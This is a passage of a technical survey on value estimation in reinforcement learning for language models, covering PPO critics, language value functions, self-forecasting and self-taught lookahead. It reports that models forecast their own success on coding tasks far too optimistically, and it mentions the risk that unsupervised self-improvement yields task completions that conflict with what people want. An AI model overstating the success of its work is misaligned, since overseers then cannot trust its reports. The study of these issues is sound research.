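A network that could predict the count in a single pass would make most of this sampling unnecessary. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in early work on training from human feedback, includes such a network, called the *critic*. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces one number per token.

With γ = 1, PPO computes the credit for token t from changes in the critic's estimates:

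$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the method bootstraps. The true reward enters only at the last token, and λ determines how far back its influence reaches. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, and the credit is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. At λ = 0, the credit is $\delta_t$, which before the last token is the difference between two estimates. The critic's training target, $\hat A_t + V(s_t)$, is therefore the final reward at λ = 1 and, before the last token, the critic's estimate for the next state at λ = 0.

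Kazemnejad and colleagues compared a PPO critic's estimates with their 256-completion values. The share of estimates within 0.05 of those values rose to only 65% over training. When they sampled five next steps from the same point, the critic identified the best one at close to chance level for most of training. It also did worse the further a solution had progressed. They suspect that it had memorised typical openings but couldn't do the same for later steps, which vary more. A standard check had not revealed these problems, since the critic explained 70 to 90% of the variance in returns. A critic can do well on this check by distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

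In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) traced much of the trouble to two common practices. One was starting the critic from a reward model, which gives misleading scores to unfinished answers, as in Nikulkov's tests. The other was setting λ to 0.95. A reward 100 tokens away then counts for only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so over a long solution the critic learns almost entirely from its own biased estimates.

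The repair starts by training the critic alone, on the observed returns of a frozen policy. After that, the critic's targets always use λ = 1, so it learns only from outcomes. The policy's credit is still bootstrapped from the critic's estimates, with λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l), which increases with the answer's length l. The credit at each point then depends mainly on about the next twentieth of the answer, whatever its length. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with known numerical answers, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 5% with plain PPO and 60% with the full method. It scored 11% without the separate first phase, 33% without the λ = 1 targets, and 45% without the length-dependent λ. Four further changes, unrelated to the critic's estimates, each contributed 5 to 14 points. DAPO, a method without a critic, had reached 50% with the same base model.

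*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which scores each answer against the average of its group, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Whether the critic helped depended on the batch size, the number of attempts that go into one update. In mathematics, the best critic variant led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO was level or ahead at 1,024 and 4,096. On terminal tasks, in which a model types commands into a computer, critics led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512 but had no lead at 2,048.

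Their explanation is that larger batches average out noise but not bias. They measure how closely an update points in the correct direction by a cosine, which is 1 for a perfect match and about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

for a batch of size B. Here c is the cosine for the average update, which bias reduces, and ν measures the noise. Take a biased critic with c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and an unbiased but noisy method with c = 1 and ν = 1,000. At B = 100 the critic is well ahead, 0.57 to 0.30. The two draw level at B = 1,500, and beyond that the unbiased method wins. In simulated control tasks, where Wei and colleagues could measure the correct direction, the formula matched closely. The noise also grew with the length of the task, so longer tasks favour critics up to larger batches.

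The critics that bootstrapped most lost their lead first. Every critic in this comparison relied less on bootstrapping than VAPO does, so it is unclear whether VAPO's lead over DAPO would survive larger batches. The critics also received information that is often unavailable, namely the reference answer and a solution for the mathematics problems and the grading tests for the terminal tasks.

Shan and colleagues suspect that a single pass through a network is too little computation to estimate value well. They trained ordinary single-pass critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times per size, to predict the success of one fixed policy. Larger critics were no more accurate, and results varied widely between runs. A critic that reasons in writing before giving a score from 0 to 10, however, improved steadily with size. Complexity theory offers a possible reason for the single-pass results.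 Some value functions require a long chain of computations, each depending on the one before, while a single pass has a fixed number of layers. This is a worst-case argument, and it doesn't show that ordinary mathematics problems are that hard.

This written-out critic also trains on observed outcomes. If r is the actual result (1 or 0) and $\hat v$ is the score divided by ten, its reward is $1 - (r - \hat v)^2$. The critic maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true probability of success. If the policy succeeds 30% of the time, a forecast of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while a forecast of 0.9 earns only 0.43. Among eight candidate next steps, the written-out critic picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for random choice. The benefit for the policy was modest. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with the written-out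 critic, 50.4% with an ordinary critic, and 50.2% with GRPO, and each iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

### Values written as text

The critic that writes out its reasoning discards that reasoning once it has produced a number. In *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the text itself as the value instead of a number. Their *language value function* might describe a tic-tac-toe position as "X holds the centre and threatens two lines, so O can only delay the loss". They argue that a number indicates how good a state is but not why, so it gives the policy no hint of what to try instead.

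To compute such texts, they translate the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, in which a state's value is the average of r + γV(s′) over the possible next steps. The language version replaces both the sum and the average with a prompted language model:

$$V_L(s) \approx G_1\big(\{\,G_2(d_n,\, V_L(s'_n))\,\}_{n=1}^{K}\big).$$

The model samples K possible next moves, and $d_n$ describes in words the n-th move, its reward, and the state it leads to. $G_2$ replaces the plus sign. It might combine "X takes the corner, no reward yet" with the next position's evaluation, "O must now block on the left", into one account of the move. $G_1$ replaces the average and merges the K accounts into a single evaluation. The model that serves as the value function then trains on these merged evaluations by next-token prediction.

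The target here is another estimate, so this is bootstrapping in natural language. Feng and colleagues also describe a version without bootstrapping, in which $G_1$ summarises completed games. In both versions, the description includes the true reward, for instance by stating that X has won. To improve the policy, they show a model several candidate moves with their evaluations, ask which is best, and train the policy on the model's reasoning and choice.

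Replacing numerical values with text loses some guarantees. An average gives a disaster with a one-in-ten chance a tenth of the weight, but a written summary may overemphasize it or leave it out. The contraction proof doesn't carry over either, because it needs a distance between value functions, and there is no ready way to measure distance between texts. Feng and colleagues tested the approach on four multi-step tasks, including a maze and tic-tac-toe. On FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, they show a model whose written reasoning had become meaningless after training on numerical rewards, while their own model still reasoned about the board.

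Merging many sampled futures inside a prompt becomes impractical when each future is long. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, avoid this by training the critic to write a short forecast of what will happen after an action, including the final reward. They need only single recorded steps, which may come from an older policy:

1. Take a recorded step: a state, an action, its reward and the next state.
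2. Let the current policy choose an action in the next state, and let the critic forecast what follows.
3. Merge the recorded step and the forecast into one description that gives more space to the near future. This emphasis plays the part of the discount factor.
4. Train the critic to produce that description from the original state and action.

An evaluator then reads several forecasts for one action and writes a critique. The model uses the critique to revise the action, and the policy is trained to produce the revised action directly. One round of revision was enough in practice. Revision avoids having to find the best action by comparing every option, which is impossible when the options are all the sentences an assistant might write.

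This method bootstraps at every step because the critic's training target includes its own next forecast. The true reward enters at the last step of each recording and must pass backwards from one description to the next. Hong and colleagues prove that the critiques rank actions in the same order as the true values, and that the policy converges to the best one. The proof assumes that merging preserves the relevant information and that all critiques can be ordered from worst to best. If a merged text omits a failed payment, for example, the first assumption fails and the next round of training uses the incomplete text. Hong and colleagues report better results than earlier training methods on reasoning, web browsing and customer-service dialogue with tools, whereas earlier work on language values mostly used simple environments such as grids.

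### Asking a model for the odds

The simplest method is to prompt the model to rate its partial solutions. Tree of Thoughts, a search method from 2023, prompts a model to propose several next steps and then rate each resulting partial solution, for example as sure, likely or impossible. The search continues from the highest-rated ones. LATS, from the same year, combines prompted ratings with a tree search similar to AlphaZero's and adds feedback from the environment, such as the results of running a program. Neither method trains the model to produce these ratings, so they depend on what it learned earlier. In Tree of Thoughts, the true reward is available only when someone checks the finished answers.

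*Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* (Brooks, Walls and colleagues, 2023) runs a whole reinforcement learning algorithm inside the prompt, without changing the weights of its model, OpenAI's Codex. A program records everything that happens in the environment. To evaluate an action, it shows Codex some similar recorded steps and has it predict the reward, whether the episode ends, the next state and the next action. It repeats this until Codex predicts the end of the episode, and the discounted sum of the predicted rewards is its estimate of the action's value. The program takes the action with the highest value, adds the real result to the record, and starts again. Since the prompts for choosing simulated actions draw on the eight most recent episodes, better behaviour also leads to better simulations.

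The value here is the result of an imagined episode, rather than an observed outcome or a figure built from another value estimate. The true reward enters through the recorded steps, which include the rewards the environment gave. The method learned good policies on six tiny tasks, including a chain of eight states and a game of catching a ball that falls five units. In a shooting game, it learned to hit one target and then both. The prompts contained hints, such as whether the current state was the goal. Of the five models tested, only the largest learned consistently.

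Later models simulate far better than Codex did, but a strong model isn't automatically a good value function. Shan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to estimate the chance that an 8-billion-parameter model would finish a half-written solution correctly. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.129 when it was told the model's size and average success rate, and 0.164 when it wasn't. Their own trained critic, which also had only 8 billion parameters, had an error of 0.051. (Without training, the same small model had an error of 0.299, worse than always answering 0.5, which gives an error of at most 0.25.) They attribute GPT-5's poor result to a lack of information about the policy, since a half-written solution doesn't show how often this weaker model goes wrong from there.

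### How well do models forecast their own success?

A model that forecasts its own success should at least be estimating value under the right policy, its own. Researchers measure two separate qualities of such forecasts, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of tasks succeed among those it gives a 70% chance. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between forecast and success rate across groups of similar forecasts. *Discrimination* is the ability to give successes higher forecasts than failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. A forecaster that gives every task the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

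Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three leading models of the time 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The tasks require changes to about four files on average. A second copy of each model, which could read the files but not run anything, estimated the chance of success at several points. Hidden tests determined whether the work had succeeded.

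| Model | Actual success | Forecast a quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | On reviewing the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

All three models were far too optimistic about finished work. Their forecasts fell during the work, but almost equally for attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, so the fall is not good evidence of growing insight. At three quarters of the way through, AUROC was 0.53, 0.64 and 0.52 in the order of the table. Forecasts made before any work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished result did, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard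 the task was.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction only made every forecast more pessimistic. Rescaling GPT's original forecasts to fit the observed results lowered the error to 0.01. This kind of rescaling can improve calibration but not discrimination, because it doesn't change the order of the forecasts.

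Smaller models tend to be worse at forecasting their own success. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares forecasts that models made from the description of a terminal task alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, the forecasts exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for the large model GLM-5.2, and by 22 and 38 points for two models with 9 billion parameters. On the harder benchmark, the models lowered their forecasts, but their success fell further, so the gaps were 2 to 3 points wider.

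How early the outcome becomes predictable depends on the task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, answer difficult research questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. The AUROC of this confidence averaged 0.85 at the end, but it was at most 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. Confidence at the halfway point averaged 77%, although only 31% of these attempts succeeded.

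Their explanation is that the models keep changing direction. In one example, a model looked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, two of which began a new approach, then rose to 85% when it found the right person. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of such questions, models changed direction at least once in 87% of attempts, and 8.5 times on average. Confidence in a line of search that the model will soon abandon is a poor guide to whether the final answer will be right. On terminal tasks, where commands have lasting effects and models change course less often, AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78.

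A low AUROC halfway through the attempts doesn't prove that the forecasts are bad. If every attempt will change direction several more times, their true values may be nearly equal, and no forecaster could reliably tell which will succeed. Running many completions from each halfway point would show whether this is the case, but it would take a lot of compute. Future changes of direction can't explain the gap between 77% and 31%, because a forecaster who allowed for them would still get the average right.

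Models can learn to forecast more accurately if training rewards accuracy. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a confidence from 0 to 100 next to every action. When an attempt ends, each number is rewarded for how close it was to the result, under the same squared-error rule as the written-out critic. These numbers are in effect a value function in the model's own text, trained on observed outcomes without bootstrapping. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model solved as many tasks as before.

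Hathidara also examined what the model had learned. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, training raised the AUROC of the model's confidence on ALFWorld from 0.52 to 0.68, but a simple formula that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79. After removing the influence of both, the trained confidence still scored 0.63, so they did not explain the whole gain. When the model trained on its own live attempts, its confidence at the first step predicted which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

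For training, ranking the steps within a task is more useful than judging how hard the task is, because the average score of a group of attempts already shows difficulty without a value function. Overestimating every value by the same amount does limited harm. When the credit for a step is the difference between two estimates, the error cancels at every step except the last, where the actual reward arrives. Errors in ranking steps don't cancel, and they change which steps the policy learns to repeat.

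## How can a model improve its value estimates without any reward?

The methods above all use a true reward at some point, but for many tasks that reward is hard to obtain. To find out whether a web agent bought the right item, someone has to check the purchase or build a test for it. But the website shows the next page after every click without any extra work. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (Mendes and Ritter, 2025) uses those pages to train a value function without any reward. Its method, *self-taught lookahead*, is the closest published counterpart of fitted value iteration for language models. A language model scores the pages that can follow the current one, and the best of those scores becomes the training target for the current page.

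### One round of training

The method uses two language models. The policy proposes actions and never changes. The value model scores states (here, a page plus its history), and it is the only one that learns. One round has six steps:

1. Take a set of tasks, such as shopping requests, and explore each one with a tree search. The value model's own scores guide the search, where some other systems use a true reward.
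2. At every page the search visits, have the policy propose several actions and carry them out. The website returns the real page that each action leads to.
3. Let the current value model score each of these successor pages. It writes a short reason first and then a number.
4. Multiply the best score by the discount factor γ. The result is the *lookahead value* of the earlier page and becomes its training target.
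5. Assemble a rationale from three parts: the action that led to the best successor, the page it led to, and the value model's reason for that page's score.
6. Fine-tune the original, untrained model to write the rationale and then the target number when given only the earlier page and its history.

In symbols, the target for state s in round k is

$$y(s) = \gamma \max_a V_k(s'_a),$$

where $s'_a$ is the state that action a leads to. This is the Bellman update without its reward term, so any information about which pages are good has to come from the value model's own scores.

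The method differs from ordinary fitted value iteration in two other ways. The model learns to write a text as well as a number, and every round starts from the original weights, so only the training examples carry over between rounds.

### A training example from a web shop

The main test was WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent receives a request, searches, opens product pages, selects options and buys something. The shop then computes a reward based on how well the product matches the request. Self-taught lookahead never uses this reward, and Mendes and Ritter block the "Buy Now" button while collecting training data.

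Suppose the request is for an on-ear USB headset with a noise-cancelling microphone for under $40. The agent has reached a page of search results, and the policy proposes opening three of the products. The products below come from a sample page in Mendes and Ritter, but the request and the scores are invented.

| Page after the click | Five scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Condenser microphone, $32.99 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 2 | 2.4 |
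| On-ear headset, $34.59 | 8, 8, 10, 8, 6 | 8.0 |
| Over-ear headset, $49.24 | 4, 4, 2, 4, 6 | 4.0 |

The value model scores each page five times, using only the scores 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the average is the page's value. A 4 means a moderate chance of leading to the right purchase, and an 8 means a very high chance. The best average is 8.0, so with no discounting (γ = 1) the results page gets a target of 8. If the untrained model had given the results page a 4 because a list of products doesn't yet show a match, training would raise that estimate toward 8.

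The training example's input is the request, the search and the results page. Its output would read roughly: "Open the $34.59 headset. Its page describes an on-ear USB headset with a noise-cancelling microphone. It meets every requirement and is within the budget. Value: 8." The reason comes from the sample with the median score.

At test time, the trained model writes the same kind of text about new pages, but it now has to predict the next action and the resulting page. The agent uses *greedy search*, which means it looks at the page each proposed action leads to, has the value model score each one, and continues from the page with the highest score. Each choice therefore uses one real step and one predicted step, without tree search.

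Several practical details made this work. The policy tended to propose the same action repeatedly, so Mendes and Ritter removed each chosen action from the list of options before prompting it again. They found the fixed scale, with a description for each score, crucial for getting consistent values from the untrained model. They also limited each attempt to five steps and trained a separate value model for each of the first four positions, because opening a product a second time is worth less than opening it the first time.

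The prompts for the untrained models also included a few example tasks, which gave the models some outside information but no rewards for the training tasks.

### How much did the value model improve?

Mendes and Ritter collected nearly 1,500 examples from 50 training tasks and used them to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it on 500 other requests in the same shop. The table shows the share of requests for which the agent bought a fully matching product under each of two policies.

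| Value model | GPT-3.5-turbo as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 26.4% | 25.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after one round | 36.6% | 40.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 40.8% |

The 39% improvement in the Mendes and Ritter abstract is relative. With the GPT-3.5-turbo policy, success rose from 26.4% to 36.6%. As a value model, the trained model roughly matched GPT-4o with one policy and scored four points lower with the other, a difference that could be due to chance on 500 tasks.

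The first row suggests that the value model was the bottleneck, since replacing the policy with a much stronger one didn't help. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a model of the same size that other researchers had trained to reason at length before answering. It did no better than the untrained Llama, so general training in reasoning was not enough to produce the gain.

Agent Q was the only method using true rewards that did better on the 500 requests, at 50.5%. It trains a policy of 46.7 billion parameters by preference optimisation on search trees. Reflexion, a prompting method in which the model reflects on feedback and tries again, reached 16.4%, and a pair of older, smaller models trained on human demonstrations and true rewards reached 28.7%. Human experts reached 59.6%. The figures in the table are somewhat inflated because they count a request as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, and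 an agent without a reward could not tell which of its three purchases was right. All five value models were allowed three attempts, so this mainly affects the comparison with people.

A second test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several Wikipedia articles. On 500 unseen questions, the trained model raised the share of correct answers from 56.4% to 61.8%, compared with 57.6% when GPT-4o was the value model. Reflexion, which could check during its attempts whether an answer was correct, reached 66%.

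Mendes and Ritter varied how much information the training examples contained to find out which parts mattered. They tested on a smaller set of 50 WebShop requests and scored the results from 0 to 100, with partial credit for products that partly matched. The average score rose from 70.0 to 70.9, then to 74.4, and reached 78.3 with the complete examples. This supports their view that the text helps the model learn more than a number alone would, but 50 requests is a small sample. On this set, the fully trained model with the GPT-3.5-turbo policy succeeded on 46% of requests, almost ten percentage points more than on the large set.

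The choice of γ had a surprisingly large effect. Success on WebShop was 46% at γ = 1 and 42% at 0.99, but only 24 to 32% at values from 0.75 to 0.95, about the same as the untrained model. In a single round, γ multiplies every target by the same factor, which should leave the ranking of pages unchanged, and greedy search uses only the ranking. Discounting itself therefore doesn't explain the drop, which suggests that the result depends on details of how the model learns to write numbers.

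### Cheaper decisions

Training also moves work from expensive models to a cheap one. Mendes and Ritter compare their agent with LATS, the tree search with prompted ratings described earlier. Including fine-tuning, their agent cost 23 times less to run than LATS and five times less than greedy search with GPT-4o as the value model. Fine-tuning took 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $1.76. These figures use prices from around April 2025, and both GPT-4o and LATS are now dated, so the ratios are a poor guide to what a developer would save today.

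The agent also visited half as many pages as LATS. On a real website, this may matter more than the amount of computation. LATS gets its reward by clicking "Buy Now" and tries again if the reward is low, so it would have to pay for its mistaken purchases. Self-taught lookahead needs no irreversible action until the agent makes its final choice.

Models smaller than 8 billion parameters generally did worse, but 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen came close to GPT-4o's performance as a value model. Mendes and Ritter had no budget to train larger models, so it is unknown whether a current frontier model would gain anything from such a round. It would have less room to improve, since its initial scores would already be much better than Llama-3.1-8B's.

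### What happened in later rounds

On WebShop, a second round removed the gain from the first, although it might be expected to help because each sweep in value iteration carries information back one more step. Success fell to 26.0% and the average score to 68.6, about the level of the untrained model. Mendes and Ritter read the outputs and found that the second simulated step often didn't match the real website.

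The way the rationales are built may explain this. In the first round, each example contains a real action and the real next page, and the model supplies only the reason and the score. In the second round, the value model's reason for a score also includes an imagined action and page, because the first round taught it to write them. Step 5 copies that text into the new training example, so the model learns to write one real step followed by an invented one, as if both had happened. It therefore passes on wrong descriptions of the website as well as the wrong scores that an ordinary value function would pass on.

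Only the benchmark's true reward revealed the fall in success. A developer without that reward might have kept the second model, although comparing the imagined pages with real ones would have given some warning. Mendes and Ritter also caution that models which improve without human supervision may learn to complete tasks in ways that conflict with what people want, so they released only the code needed to reproduce their experiments.

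Further rounds worked better on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The model rates each position as impossible, likely or sure. Starting from 2, 3, 4 and 5, a player who adds 2 and 3 is left with 5, 4 and 5, which cannot make 24. A model might still rate this position "likely", since 5 × 4 + 5 comes close. After one more move, only two numbers remain, such as 20 and 5 or 9 and 5, and it is much easier to see that neither pair makes 24. The target for the earlier position is the best rating among its proposed successors, so if the model rates them all "impossible", the target is correctly "impossible" too.

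Mendes and Ritter ran four rounds of 25 puzzles each, with GPT-4o as the policy. They tested the value models on 50 puzzles from training and on 50 new ones that people find harder. Performance rose in each of the first three rounds on the training puzzles, but fell and then rose on the new ones. In the end, the trained Llama model matched or beat GPT-4o as a value model on both sets.

They suggest the dip occurred because accurate ratings of finished positions had not yet affected the ratings of earlier ones. A position with three numbers is two moves from the end, so ratings of finished positions need two rounds to influence its target. Until then, the model trains on its own guesses about unfinished positions and may lose some of the original model's general ability. This is plausible, but the new puzzles were also harder, so novelty may not be the only reason for the difference.

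Repeated lookahead is also much easier in the puzzle than in a shop. A short string of numbers describes a position completely, and arithmetic is enough to predict the next one, whereas a model can't calculate what an unseen product page will contain. Mendes and Ritter used the policy's own arithmetic in place of an environment. They also kept examples from earlier rounds and, when a position came up again, used only its latest rating.

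### How much does an imagined next step add?

Self-taught lookahead relies on the assumption that a model judges a page better after describing what would come next. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested a version of this assumption with prompted models that had no training in lookahead. Chen and Chen used ALFWorld, the text-based household simulation mentioned earlier, where a planning program can compute the best action exactly. The model scored four possible actions, each with a short note attached, before choosing one. Chen and Chen changed only the notes. They also let the larger models complete whole tasks, choosing among actions the models proposed themselves.

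| Note attached to each action | Llama-3.1-8B, single decisions | Qwen3.8-27B, single decisions | Qwen3.8-27B, whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| Simulations swapped between actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 76.1% |
| What the agent last saw at that place | 64.3% | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| The real next observation | 78.7% | 93.8% | 88.8% |

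At single decisions, seeing the real next observation helped the models a lot, but their own simulations didn't help. Swapping the simulations made their choices worse, so the models were clearly using them, and the problem was what the simulations contained. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Mendes and Ritter trained, described 86% of impossible actions as if they had succeeded. Qwen was far more accurate, but it mostly recognised failures where its scores already ranked the impossible action last.

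Over whole tasks, Qwen's simulations helped as much as the real observations, even though they were usually wrong. When the agent followed a simulation that placed the target object somewhere new, the object was there only 32% of the time. Chen and Chen conclude that the simulation works mainly as a reminder. It restates what the model remembers and believes about a place when the model has to choose, so the agent doesn't have to search a long history. A note that repeated the last observation of a place, with no prediction, produced two thirds of the gain. With a second model, Gemma-4-31B, simulations raised success from 70.9% to 76.9%, but the model reached 77.6% by taking its first choice without scoring anything.

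These results don't contradict the gains on WebShop, because Mendes and Ritter train on real transitions, which can give the model new knowledge about the shop. Chen and Chen found that outside knowledge of this kind helps. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at single decisions rose by 5.0 points when it read simulations written by Qwen.

However, their results suggest simpler explanations for part of the WebShop gain. The trained model may be no better at predicting pages, and may instead benefit from restating the request next to each product or from having practised the scoring task. One could test this by training a second model on rationales swapped between pages. If it improved almost as much, the lookahead's content would not be the cause. In 2026, Che and colleagues and Yu Wang ran related controls on agents trained to predict their environment. According to Chen and Chen, much of the benefit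 remained when the prediction targets were mismatched or had no content.

### Work since 2025

No one appears to have published an independent replication of self-taught lookahead. Later work has used parts of the idea, usually with more outside information.

One line of work tries to make the imagined steps more accurate. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) has an agent describe the current state and predict the next one while it acts, then replaces both descriptions with the true states before fine-tuning, so the agent never trains on its own mistakes about the environment. This would address the problem Mendes and Ritter met in their second round. *ProAct* (2026) starts from the same concern, that small errors in simulated steps add up quickly. It runs a real search, compresses the result into a chain of reasoning, and trains the agent on that chain. The resulting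 4-billion-parameter model outperformed every open model in the comparison. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) uses a separate model for prediction, trained on expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts, and lets the agent vary how far it looks ahead.

*Gated-BEPO* (2026) examines the update itself. It computes values for the states an agent has visited in ALFWorld, starting from the observed returns. Averaging over a state's observed successors gave much better results than taking the best one. The proposed reason is that the maximum gives too much weight to rare transitions, and to successors that only seem to follow from a state because the method has confused that state with a similar one. WebShop is more predictable, so this problem may be smaller there, but self-taught lookahead also takes a maximum over noisy scores and so has the bias that Thrun and Schwartz calculated. With averaging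 and true returns, running many rounds did no harm in *Gated-BEPO*. The estimates settled after about ten rounds, and success was similar after ten and twenty.

The most similar method is the language critic of Hong and colleagues, which also bootstraps from its own forecasts but relies on the true reward and trains the policy too. Mendes and Ritter kept the policy fixed, so they show that an agent can choose better among the actions it already proposes, but not that it learns to propose better ones. Researchers have since gone back to using WebShop's reward. For example, *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to train the agent directly.

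## Which assumptions of value iteration fail, and what takes their place?

Mendes and Ritter's self-taught lookahead copies the Bellman update but meets few of the conditions under which theorists have proved that the update works. Munos and Szepesvári assume a finite set of actions, a maximum taken over all of them, rewards that come from the task and have an upper limit, and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. They also assume that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and that a simulator can produce a transition from any state on request. Mendes and Ritter acknowledge that their method has no true reward, uses a value model that reads the whole history, and treats actions as deterministic.

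Most of these departures make the value estimates noisier or increase the compute needed to produce them. Removing the true reward matters more because it changes what the values measure.

### Lookahead without a reward

If every reward is zero, the Bellman update shrinks to $V_{k+1}(s) = \gamma \max_a V_k(s'_a)$. Applying it k times gives

$$V_k(s) = \gamma^k \max_{x \in R_k(s)} V_0(x),$$

where $R_k(s)$ contains every state in which the agent can be k steps after leaving s. In words, k rounds of lookahead find the best score that the untrained model gave to any state k steps ahead, and multiply it by $\gamma^k$. At γ = 0.9, that factor is 0.35 after ten rounds and 0.005 after fifty. The values fade to zero everywhere. The contraction argument predicts this, because zero is the correct value of every state in a problem that never pays anything. No round adds information about which outcomes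 are good, since every score in the formula comes from $V_0$.

Setting γ to 1 prevents the fading but can give every page the same value. Many websites have back buttons, so after enough rounds $R_k(s)$ may include every page, whatever s is. Each page's value is then the highest score that the untrained model gave to any page on the site.

Most tasks end, however, and a finished state has no successors from which the update could compute a new score. If a programmer sets all finished states to zero, every other value becomes zero after as many rounds as the longest path has steps. Suppose instead that each finished state x keeps the score g(x) that the model gave it, and that every path ends. The values then settle at

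$$V(s) = \max_{x}\ \gamma^{d(s,x)}\, g(x),$$

where x ranges over the finished states within reach of s, and d(s, x) is the smallest number of steps to x. This is exactly the optimal value function of an ordinary task whose only reward is γg(x) for arriving at x. The model's judgments of finished states therefore act as a hidden reward. The convergence proofs apply again, but the resulting policy is optimal for the model's opinion of finished work, which may differ from the task.

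Suppose an agent in state s can go to A or B, each of which leads to one final state. The untrained model scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.7, so the agent would choose B. The model scores the final state after A at 0.9 and the one after B at 0.2. With γ = 0.9, one round of lookahead changes A's score to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and B's to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the agent now chooses A. If the final states' scores are right, this improves the choice without using any reward, but lookahead can't correct those scores if they are wrong.

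Now suppose the model misjudges B's end and gives it 0.95. Then B gets 0.855 and beats A's 0.81. Further rounds give the same values and can't correct the mistake, because the update never changes the two final scores. Trying B once and observing the true reward would reveal it.

Lookahead of this kind helps only if the model evaluates finished or nearly finished states better than earlier ones. The Game of 24 meets this condition almost perfectly, since the model only has to check whether the last remaining number is 24. It is less clear whether WebShop does, because Mendes and Ritter blocked the "Buy Now" button during data collection, so their search never reached a completed purchase. In effect, the reward was the untrained model's estimate of how well the last page matched the request. Comparing a product description with a request is probably easier than predicting from a list of search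 results where a click will lead, which would explain the gain in the first round. But if the model overrates a certain kind of product page, training will teach it to prefer the search results that lead there.

The hidden reward can also shift between rounds. In the example, the two final scores stay constant because they are entries in a table, but fine-tuning changes the weights that produce all scores, including those of final states. *Approximate Dynamic Programming* advises fixing goal states at known values, which engineers can't do without a reward. They could at least use the original model to score the final states in every round, which would keep its mistakes constant.

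### Histories in place of states

For an agent, as for plain text, the complete history is a Markov state by construction. It already contains all earlier histories, so adding them can't improve any prediction of the next step. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) states this formally for agents that search for information.

This holds even if the agent can't see the environment's full state. *AMBER* (2026), which trains web agents, treats a website as a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The site has a true state, but the agent receives only an observation of it, such as a screenshot or a text version of the page. The history still determines how likely each hidden state is. These probabilities form the *belief state*, which, as *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) notes, contains everything in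 the history that matters for what comes next.

If the state is the full history, almost no state occurs twice. With five possible actions per step, there are nearly ten million different histories of ten steps, even if the environment involves no chance. Two shoppers who reach the same headset through different searches are in different states. A table of values would need a separate entry for each, and nothing learned from one shopper would help the other. The method therefore depends completely on the model generalising between similar histories. Using full histories also weakens the theoretical guarantees, because the concentrability coefficient, which grows when a policy visits states that were rare in training, can be as large as the number of histories.

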